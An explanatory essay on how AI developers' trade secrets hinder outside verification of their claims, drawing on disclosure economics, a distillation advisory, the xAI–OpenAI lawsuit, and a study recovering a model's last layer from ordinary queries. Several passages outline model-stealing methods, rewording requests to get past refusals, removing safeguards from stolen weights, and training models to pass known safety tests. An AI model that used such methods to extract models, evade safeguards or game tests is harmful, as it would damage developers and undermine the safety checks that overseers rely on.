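# Intellectual property and the verification of claims about AI systems

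## What is a verifiable claim, and what do AI developers keep secret?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about what their systems can do, how they built them and how safe they are. Customers, regulators and courts rely on these claims, but checking them often requires material that the developer keeps secret for commercial reasons. Intellectual property law protects much of this material by giving people rights over inventions, writings and confidential know-how. A developer's interest in secrecy therefore conflicts with other people's interest in checking whether its claims are true.

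Suppose a developer says that its newest model, the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT, "refuses to help with weapons." An outsider can ask the product for bomb-making instructions and get a refusal, but that is weak evidence. A differently worded request might succeed. The refusal might come from the model itself or from a separate filter that the developer could switch off at any time, and the developer's own tests might concern a version that it no longer sells. The claim is also vague, since an ordinary chemistry lesson helps with weapons a little. The outsider first needs a more precise claim, and then access to things that only the developer holds.

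### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can show to be likely true or false. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Brundage and colleagues had in mind claims that nobody is likely to prove with certainty, so the evidence only has to be able to raise or lower an outsider's confidence.

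Many of the claims that developers make are too vague to verify. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a promise to act in line with society's interests, which no record could contradict. They also give the example of a promise to follow specified rules on data use, which an outsider with the right records could check. In their view, narrow properties of a system are generally easier to verify than broad ones, but the public mostly cares about the broad ones, such as whether the system is safe.

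Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence handle this tension by breaking a broad claim into parts. In a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a top-level claim rests on subclaims, and an argument links each subclaim to evidence such as test results or design records. Anything the developer asserts without justification counts as an assumption. The weapons claim could be broken into subclaims specific enough to be proved false. One might be that trained testers, in a fixed number of attempts, obtained no usable recipe for any agent on a named list. Another might be that the model they tested is the one on sale.

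Developers' claims fall into three kinds, which call for different evidence:

- Claims about outputs concern what a system does in use. The weapons claim is one, and so is a score on an exam. Anyone who can use the system can at least begin to test them.
- Claims about how the developer built the system concern the past, for example that the training data contained no pirated books. Running the finished system rarely settles such a claim, because the evidence is in the data and in the records of training.
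- Claims about how the company behaves concern people and procedures: that staff assessed the risks before release, say, or that the company will report any harm it discovers. Many of these are promises, so part of the evidence does not exist yet.

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their report, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. They pointed out that airline passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not the manufacturers' publicity. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and proposed ten mechanisms for producing comparable evidence about AI. Four are institutional: third-party audits, red teaming (organised attempts to find flaws by acting as attackers), bounties for people who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents.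 Three involve software: audit trails, research on interpretability (the effort to understand a model's workings) and machine-learning techniques that preserve privacy. Three involve hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing for academics.

Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reason to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that could be misused, but saw a problem in the incentive these concerns create to evade scrutiny. They proposed giving an auditor, independent of the developer, privileged and secured access to the private material. They left the treatment of proprietary data in such an audit as a difficult open problem.

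### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. TRIPS, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, sets minimum rules for the organization's members. The invention must be new, involve an inventive step and be capable of industrial application, and protection must last at least twenty years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe this as an exchange of exclusivity for nearly immediate public access to the information. An outsider who wants to check how a patented method works can read the patent.

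Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. TRIPS protects computer code as a literary work, so a rival who copies a developer's code infringes copyright. It also protects a compilation of data if the selection or arrangement of the contents is an intellectual creation, but not the data itself. Copyright gives little protection to a company whose advantage lies in its methods, because a rival who learns how a training method works can write new code for it without infringing copyright.

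A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Article 39 of TRIPS sets three conditions:

- The information is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

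The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) contains the same test in almost the same words. The American definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all forms of financial, business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information has economic value because it is secret. In 2016 Congress amended the definition so that the information must be secret from anyone who could profit from its disclosure or use, rather than from "the public".

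Trade secret law forbids theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but it allows people to work the secret out for themselves. The American statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means". According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the European directive also allows people to observe, study or test a publicly available product. A trade secret therefore has no fixed term, and can last longer than any patent or end as soon as a competitor works it out.

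Practical and contractual obstacles make competitors less likely to discover how an AI system works. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a system for making decisions about people, such as a tool that scores loan applicants, runs in private and gives its results to many separate individuals, so a competitor has no product to take apart. The company that uses it may also be the only one with the data needed to build it. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor whose work Rutgers Law summarises, has shown that companies such as OpenAI combine trade secret law with terms of use that restrict reverse engineering of their models. A user who probes ChatGPT to learn how it works may therefore break a contract without committing theft.

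According to Hrdy's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), AI developers choose secrecy over patents mainly because the secret is easy to keep. A patent application can become public in as little as 18 months. Patent examiners may also reject an algorithm as an abstract idea, and American law requires a human inventor, which rules out patents on inventions made purely by AI. A patent on a hidden algorithm is also hard to enforce because its owner would have to detect the algorithm's use inside a rival's closed system, which is much the same problem an outsider faces in checking that rival's claims. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the rise in trade secret lawsuits partly to the scarcity of other protection for AI technology.

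The condition about reasonable steps matters most for verification. According to Hrdy, courts give heavy weight to passwords, compiled code and restrictive terms of use as evidence that a company has guarded its secrets, but some have held that a company forfeits protection for software features that any user can see without being obliged to keep them confidential. A developer that gave its secrets to an auditor without a confidentiality agreement would risk losing legal protection for them as well as control of the information.

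### Seven kinds of secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists seven kinds of information that a model's owner may want to keep from the public or from outside evaluators (who have their own secrets, such as unpublished test questions). The most closely guarded are the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, based on 2024 estimates, and anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that spending. They raise the same concern about other internals, such as the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

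Architecture, training methods and sampling procedures are know-how. A model's architecture is its internal structure, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. Sampling procedures are the ways a finished model produces its answers, including methods that use more computing power per question to get a better result. Advances in any of these let a developer do more with the same hardware. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its 2020 paper but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, citing "the competitive landscape".

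Training data can be expensive, especially when it records human judgements of a model's answers. It can also be exclusive to one company, as with Meta's Facebook and Instagram posts and Google's YouTube videos. A developer may not want to identify the exact version of a model under test, because the safest version may not be the most commercially useful, and being vague would let it submit one version to evaluators and sell another. It may also withhold details of its safeguards, because attackers could use them to get round the safeguards and competitors could copy them.

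Each of these secrets leaves some claim hard to check:

| Kept secret | A claim that becomes hard to check | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "No rewording of a request will get weapons instructions out of the model." | A search for such wordings, guided by the model's internals |
| Architecture | "Our gains come from better design, not from more computing power." | The number, size and type of the layers |
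| Training methods | "We trained the model itself to refuse, and do not rely on a filter." | Records of the safety training |
| Training data | "The model solves problems that it has never seen." | A search of the data for the test problems |
| Model versions | "The model that passed the test is the one our customers use." | A reliable identifier for each version |
| Sampling procedures | "Users get the performance that we reported." | The computing power spent on each answer, in the test and in the product |
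| Safeguards | "Our safeguards block dangerous answers." | The same test on the model with and without them |

A well-known example of the claim about unseen problems comes from 2023, when researchers at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues note that this looks less impressive once you know that the training data may have included many such drawings, since a public web page collects TikZ pictures of animals. Outsiders without access to the training data cannot tell whether GPT-4 drew the unicorn by reasoning or by recalling similar drawings.

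Developers would lose little by disclosing some of the evidence. A version identifier, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as an early step, can be an arbitrary string that reveals nothing about the model. Developers have the most to lose from disclosing evidence about training data, which they withhold for several separate reasons.

### Reasons other than commerce

Developers withhold information partly for commercial advantage, but they also cite security, personal privacy and legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats privacy, security and trade secrets as separate objections to transparency. The security concerns are that a hostile state could steal a model's weights, or that someone could use details of the safeguards to defeat them. Datasets may also contain people's messages, photographs or medical details, which data protection law may forbid a company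 to share. Legal risk is more awkward to cite in public. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer may keep its datasets closed to protect itself against liability for copyright infringement, or to hide mishandling of data.

These reasons call for different remedies. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor largely addresses commercial concerns, because competitors learn nothing. It does less for security if the auditor's computers are easy to break into. It may not help when the developer fears liability, because an accurate finding is what the developer wants to avoid. Privacy is often the easiest objection to answer because, according to the California report, the vast majority of the information about AI models sought in transparency proposals would not expose personal details.

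Companies sometimes mix these reasons. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how hackers broke into Diebold voting machines and manipulated them. Diebold described the events as "potential violations of licensing agreements and intellectual property rights". It was treating a security failure as a commercial matter, though voters had an obvious interest in knowing about it.

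A company that keeps nothing secret may still be unable to answer questions about its AI system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of firms that sell AI to governments, vendors explained that they build on other companies' models, such as GPT-4. When a public agency asks about the training data, the vendor often has no access to that information. A disclosure requirement that applied only to vendors would not cover the companies that have it.

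### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access, which ordinary customers have, lets a person only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate values mentioned above). Grey-box access lets them inspect only some of these internals.

Small differences in an evaluator's access to a model can matter. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, then choosing one. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can learn how often the model gives a certain answer without asking the same question hundreds of times, which makes reliable tests cheaper to run. But as Bucknall and colleagues point out, researchers have also used these probabilities to extract undisclosed facts about a model's architecture, so developers have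 a reason to hide the probabilities.

In the weapons example, an evaluator with black-box access can refute the claim by getting the model to produce one working recipe. A thousand refusals support the claim only weakly, because they show only that those thousand wordings failed. With white-box access, the evaluator can use the model's internals to guide an automated search for a wording that works. If a thorough search finds none, that is stronger evidence for the claim than the refusals are. If the developer also claims that its staff ran such tests before release, the evaluator will need documents and interviews to check this, even with full access to the model.

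## Why does outside oversight depend on verification?

An overseer is anyone outside a company who tries to influence what it does, such as a regulator enforcing a rule, a customer enforcing a contract, an insurer setting a premium or a campaigner applying public pressure. All of them need facts about the company to do this. A regulator cannot fine a developer for skipping a safety test unless it knows the developer skipped it, and an insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has to charge them the same.

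The developer holds most of these facts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a developer's tests, whether the results apply more widely, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. An overseer can ask the developer, but the answer carries little information if a dishonest company could give the same one without consequences. Suppose only six of ten developers tested whether their models help with weapons, and a regulator asks all ten if they ran the test. If nothing happens to those who lie, all ten may say yes, and the regulator still does not know which four to investigate. A law, contract or public campaign demanding the test would not help, because the overseer could not tell which developers had complied.

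Honest developers also lose when buyers cannot verify claims about quality. Economists call this the "lemons problem", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. As Grossman (1981) summarises it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, if buyers cannot learn the quality of what they are buying, everything sells at the same price, and sellers of poor goods have an interest in hiding their poor quality. A developer that spends heavily on safety then cannot charge more for it, so it has less reason to spend.

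Outside oversight needs verification even when developers are honest, because a company can sincerely believe a claim that a competent outsider would find wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They also note that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

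### Deterring false claims

A developer that cares only about money will make a false claim if it expects to gain more than it loses. Let *G* be the gain from the claim, *F* the penalty if someone detects that it is false, and *p* the probability of detection. The expected penalty is *p* times *F*, so the developer has no reason to lie when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a false safety claim would bring in $10 million and the penalty is $100 million. The chance of detection must then be at least 10%. At 5%, the expected penalty is only $5 million, and lying pays. (If the developer also has to hand back the $10 million when caught, the required chance falls slightly, to about 9%.)

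A legislature could make up for weak detection with a larger penalty. If outsiders would catch only one false claim in a hundred, a penalty of $1 billion would deter a lie worth less than $10 million. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may hesitate to impose a penalty far larger than the harm. With penalties limited, larger gains require more reliable detection. If a developer stood to gain $1 billion from a false claim and could lose at most $1 billion, only certain detection would deter the lie.

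Secrecy lowers *p* much more for some claims than for others. Millions of customers can test a claim about a product's everyday performance, so a developer that exaggerates has a good chance of being found out. Very few people can check a claim about training data or tests that staff ran before release. If penalties are equal, false claims should therefore be most common where outsiders have the least access.

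The check also has to be accurate. Suppose it wrongly condemns 4% of honest developers. An honest developer then faces an expected penalty of $4 million, so the check deters lying only if it catches at least 14% of false claims. A check that condemned honest and dishonest developers equally often would not deter anyone, however large the penalty. The condition also assumes that the developer correctly estimates its chance of being caught, and that the people who decide what to claim would bear the loss. A penalty that falls on the company may not deter an executive who expects to leave before anyone checks.

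### Silence as evidence

A developer can also avoid the risk of lying by saying nothing. Two papers from 1981 argue that, under certain conditions, silence does not help the developer.

Grossman imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers can count them after the sale. The seller may leave the label blank or make it vague, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the label is blank, they should conclude the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyers again.

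Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose there are many developers, their safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay according to the safety they expect. At first, only developers above 0.8 prove their safety. The silent ones then average 0.4, so buyers pay them 0.4, and every silent developer above 0.4 can do better by proving its safety. When they do, the average among the silent falls to 0.2, and more developers gain by proving theirs. This continues until only the least safe developer has nothing to gain. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the process cannot stop earlier, because the average safety of a silent group is always lower than that of its safest member, who therefore has a reason to leave it.

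In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applies similar reasoning to what he calls a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what evidence to give a buyer or regulator. If communication costs nothing and the buyer or regulator can tell when evidence is withheld, they should assume that whatever is missing is very unfavourable. The interested party then does best to reveal everything.

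If these conditions held for AI, a law against lying might be enough, and governments would have less need to make developers disclose information publicly. But Milgrom acknowledges that one of the conditions is extreme. The decision-maker must be able to verify both the evidence and the statement "I have reported everything I know." If a developer runs fifty safety tests and publishes ten, readers may not know that the other forty exist.

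Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. By the same reasoning, if a developer publishes ten comparable test scores, readers should assume that any score it left out is no better than the lowest of the ten.

In practice, sellers often stay silent about quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why unravelling fails. Three explanations apply directly to AI: disclosure is costly, the seller may not know its own quality, and buyers may be too trusting.

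### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. This cost might be the expense of producing and verifying the evidence, or the commercial damage when competitors learn from it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) describes the result as a quality threshold, where a manager releases information above it and withholds anything below it.

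The threshold is easy to calculate when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the cost of disclosure *c* and the threshold *t*. Every developer below *t* stays silent, so silent developers average *t*/2, and buyers pay them that much. A developer exactly at the threshold would receive *t* by proving its quality but would pay *c* to do so. It is indifferent between the two when

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

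If disclosure costs 0.2, every developer below 0.4 stays silent. Buyers can no longer treat silence as proof that a developer is among the worst, because the silent group includes dangerous developers at 0.05 and middling ones at 0.39. Buyers pay each silent developer 0.2. The developer at 0.39 is worth nearly twice that, but proving it would leave the developer with 0.19 after the cost of disclosure. If that cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses anything.

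Now suppose an auditor can check the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Competitors learn less, so the cost of disclosing falls, say to 0.05. Only developers with quality below 0.1 now stay silent, and buyers can again treat silence as a bad sign. The total cost also falls, even though more developers pay it. At a cost of 0.2, 60% of developers disclose, and the average cost across all developers is 0.12. At 0.05, 90% disclose, and the average is 0.045. These numbers are only illustrative, since they assume that quality is evenly spread and that every developer faces the same cost, but they show how confidential checking could reveal more to the public than a demand for open publication that developers can refuse.

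The model may also explain why an industry might resist disclosure that its better firms would choose individually. As Smith points out, disclosure does not change the average price, because good firms gain only what silent firms lose. Firms as a group therefore lose the cost of disclosing, and would do better on average if they could all commit in advance to saying nothing. The public may still benefit, because it learns which products to avoid.

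Smith notes that the model is often criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure does not depend on how good the firm is. A better AI developer probably does face a higher cost, since a company with an unusually effective training method has more to lose by revealing it. Smith cites Alfred Wagenhofer (1990), who studied firms that fear disclosure will provoke a harmful response, such as a competitor entering their market. In some of these cases only firms of moderate quality disclose, so silence could mean that a firm is very good or very bad.

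Publishing only the verdict of a confidential audit may reveal less about each developer, but it could tell the public more overall if developers are free to refuse an audit, because more of them may agree to one. *Coarse Grades*, a theoretical paper on certification, compares exact scores with broader grades such as pass or fail. A mediocre firm that passes gets the same grade as better firms, so it is more willing to bear the cost of certification. The paper proves that a certifier who wants to inform the public as much as possible always withholds some detail, and that pass or fail is best under plausible conditions.

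### When developers do not know, or buyers do not ask

Silence is also ambiguous if the developer may have nothing to report. Smith describes Ronald Dye's (1985) model, in which some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one of them. Suppose that quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, that disclosure is free, and that half of all developers have never tested their models. Solving Smith's equation for this case gives a threshold of about 0.41. A developer that has tested its model and found its quality below that level does best to keep quiet.

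A developer may also choose to stay ignorant, because if it avoids running a test, it has no bad result to explain. Making disclosure easier does not solve this problem. An overseer needs to know whether the test took place, so it must either require the test or check the developer's records.

Even when developers know their quality and can disclose it for free, unravelling depends on the audience being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The other member, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, every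 sender with a number above 1 should have reported it, and receivers should have treated silence as a 1.

Senders instead withheld low numbers, and most receivers consistently guessed too high when they heard nothing. The mistakes persisted even though participants swapped roles at random and nearly all of them had played both within a few rounds. In the journal version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) added that senders' beliefs about how receivers would behave were accurate on average, so the senders were knowingly profiting from the receivers' mistakes.

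Receivers did learn when the experimenters told them the true number after every round, and play then moved towards full disclosure. Jin and colleagues consider such feedback unrealistic for most markets, where buyers seldom discover the quality that a seller didn't disclose. Telling receivers what share of senders had reported each number also helped, and is more practical. Telling them only the average of the reported numbers made no difference.

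The experiment used a simple game with small stakes, and a regulator or a large corporate customer may be more suspicious than its participants were. But ordinary users of an AI product rarely learn how it would have done on a test its developer never mentioned. They resemble the receivers who got no feedback, so developers can probably leave out a good deal without making the public suspicious.

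### Competitors as an audience

Developers also need to check each other's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* asks how a developer could verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage. It argues that claims outsiders can check would reduce the pressure on everyone to cut corners.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release by three months for safety tests. If both delay, each gains $5 million compared with both rushing, because neither suffers a costly failure. If only one delays, it loses $10 million in sales to the other. A developer that rushes gets neither the gain nor the loss, whatever its competitor does. Delaying is therefore worthwhile only if the developer thinks its competitor is at least two-thirds likely to delay too. Both may be willing to run the tests but rush anyway because neither believes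 the other will delay. Credible evidence that the competitor is testing would change the decision without any new law or penalty.

Verification helps less if rushing is the better choice even when the competitor delays. Suppose a developer that rushes alone gains $8 million by taking its competitor's customers. Each developer would then prefer to rush while the other delays, and proof that the other is delaying would not remove the temptation. To prevent this, the two would need an agreement with penalties, a regulator, or a relationship long enough for each to stop cooperating if the other did. All of these still require a way to find out who rushed.

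Secrecy is especially awkward here because the developer most wants to keep its secrets from the same people who need reassurance. Detailed test records could show a competitor how capable the next model is and when it will be ready. An auditor trusted by both sides could confirm that the tests took place without disclosing the records.

### Objections

Some forms of oversight seem to need little verification. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was, so a court does not have to decide whether its safety tests were adequate. Grossman describes warranties as a private version of the same idea. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a guarantee of quality. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers should suspect that it is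 hiding something.

Liability reduces the number of claims an overseer has to check, but it raises new ones about causes. In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the product. The harm done by an AI system often depends on its users as well. For example, someone who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help may also have used a library. A court may need logs and test results that the developer holds to establish what the chatbot contributed. Liability also deters poorly when the possible harm is greater than everything the company owns. Insurance can cover more of the harm, but the insurer needs to know how risky the developer is.

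An outright ban also makes oversight simpler, because the overseer only has to check whether the forbidden thing exists, without making difficult judgements about how safe it is. Anyone can check whether a banned product is on public sale. But if the ban covers training a certain kind of model, or using one inside the company, the overseer may need access to check the developer's denial.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that some important claims cannot be verified at all. No test available today can establish that a model will never behave dangerously, and no record can prove that a company will keep a promise next year. Overseers can instead check something narrower, such as whether the model behaved safely in a specified set of tests. But a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.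 Overseers can also place the burden of proof on the developer, as Grossman's buyers do, and refuse permission for anything it cannot show to be safe. This protects the public but also blocks some safe systems.

Verification may also achieve little if nobody has the power to act on the result. Under the deterrence condition, a $5 million penalty will not deter a lie worth $10 million, even if detection is certain. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges this limit and says that governments and standards organisations must also align developers' incentives with the public interest. Verified information can still have some effect without a regulator, because customers may switch products, investors may sell their shares and insurers may raise their prices. These responses depend on having a realistic alternative, which people affected by a system they never chose to use, such as applicants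 screened by an employer's software, usually lack.

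## What would developers lose by disclosing more?

How much a developer loses by publishing a secret depends on what its competitors can do with it. Some secrets would hardly help a rival, while others cost so much to discover that no company would have paid for the research if it had expected to publish the results.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Information is hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Suppose a small laboratory finds a way to train models at half the usual cost and offers it to a large one. The large laboratory wants to know how the method works before it pays. If the small laboratory explains, the large one can decline the offer and use the method anyway. Otherwise,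 the large one has to guess what the method is worth. Arrow suggests that such a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past, in which case even an exceptional method would sell for only an average price.

As Arrow notes, the paradox disappears if the seller keeps legal control over the use of the information. A patent gives that control, but AI developers mostly prefer secrecy to patents. A confidentiality agreement gives partial control, so disclosing information to one person who has signed one is much less risky than disclosing it to the public.

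Arrow also saw that a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on experiments, most of them failures, to find a better training method. The method earns it an extra $100 million a year for as long as rivals lack it, and a rival that reads a description can adopt it for $1 million. The developer breaks even if the secret lasts six months and makes a $50 million profit if it lasts a year. If it has to publish at once, competition soon passes the savings on to customers, and the developer loses most of what it spent.

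Arrow argued that once a discovery exists, the efficient course is to let everyone use it for the cost of passing it on. A company that keeps it exclusive leaves it underused. But free distribution gives nobody a commercial reason to do the research.

Weights are even easier to copy than methods. A rival that learns a training method still needs engineers, data and computing power to apply it, but a thief who copies the weights has the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers also hold versions of their models that never had safety training, so a thief who took one of those might not need to retrain it.

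Secrecy may also make the industry safer if the leading developer is careful. A developer with a year's lead can spend some of that time on testing, but may feel pressed to release quickly if it has just published its methods. This argument depends on the leader using its lead for testing, which outsiders cannot know without checking.

### Copying through the product

Arrow observed that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it. AI developers face this problem with every answer they sell, because a competitor can use the answers to train its own model. In this technique, which engineers call distillation, a developer trains a cheaper "student" model to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao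 Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model made by Alibaba.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from American models, partly through resellers that hid the companies' identities, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its scale and targeting in this case and to breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

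The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, on the grounds that it leaves out the cost of the data acquired by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the advisory's sharpest line, because the figure had led markets to believe that a leading model could be cheap to build. The figure is a claim about how DeepSeek built its system, and outsiders cannot check it without the company's records.

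They cannot easily check the accusation either. The best evidence would be account records and query logs, which the American companies hold. Some details in the advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release them until August and September 2025.

According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, when American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap,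 while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Even if the accusation is correct, it supports only some kinds of secrecy. A distiller needs a large supply of good answers, which any paying customer can get. Withholding a safety report or the names of data sources does not hinder distillation. Developers do have a reason to hide the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before answering, since the agencies report that Chinese companies extracted it to train their own models.

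Defences against distillation could also interfere with outside testing. The agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns of use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An independent researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions may look much like a distiller, and could receive altered answers without knowing it. A developer could avoid this by registering trusted testers, but those testers could then no longer test the product anonymously.

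### Recovering part of a model

Besides copying a model's behavior through distillation, outsiders can recover some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to recover the last layer of several commercial models.

A language model calculates probabilities for the next word from a list of scores, one for each entry in its vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. The model's last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, and engineers call the length of that shorter list the hidden dimension. In symbols, *z* = *Wx*, where *z* is the list of scores, *W* is the last layer's table of weights and *x* is the shorter list.

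Suppose a tiny model calculates three scores from two numbers. If you plot each set of scores as a point in three-dimensional space, every point lies on the same flat plane, whatever you ask the model. Once you find the plane, you know that the model works from two numbers, and you can learn something about *W* from the plane's angle. The same reasoning applied to a real model gives the hidden dimension and then the last layer, except that you can't distinguish between versions of the layer that would produce identical scores.

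Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had kept these facts secret, but they are a small part of what a competitor would need to rebuild the models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that nobody has extended the technique to deeper layers because of limits on what a model's output scores reveal, not because researchers have overlooked a method.

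The method worked on services that showed users the model's probabilities in full or let them adjust the scores of particular words. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that after the researchers warned them, Google and OpenAI added defences that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities from the public also makes outside tests more expensive, but a developer could still show them to an auditor.

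### Copying through staff

Arrow also mentioned that people spread information when they change jobs, and many trade secret lawsuits begin this way. According to ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*, companies and individuals filed a record 1,500 trade secret cases in American federal courts in 2025. Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026) reports that cases in California's federal courts rose 73%, from 120 to 208. These figures cover every industry, so they do not show how much of the increase came from AI. LexisNexis, whose analytics business compiled them, cites more frequent job changes as one influence.

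Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI's request for six months to investigate and strengthen its case, saying the company should have investigated before suing.

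She dismissed the revised suit for good on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports her ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

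The ruling concerns what xAI could allege against OpenAI, and it does not establish that the departing employees took nothing. Much of the evidence about how a company uses information is inside that company, so a developer that suspects a rival of using its secrets has the same difficulty as a regulator that doubts a safety claim. If the courts offer only limited help after a leak, developers have good reason to prevent leaks.

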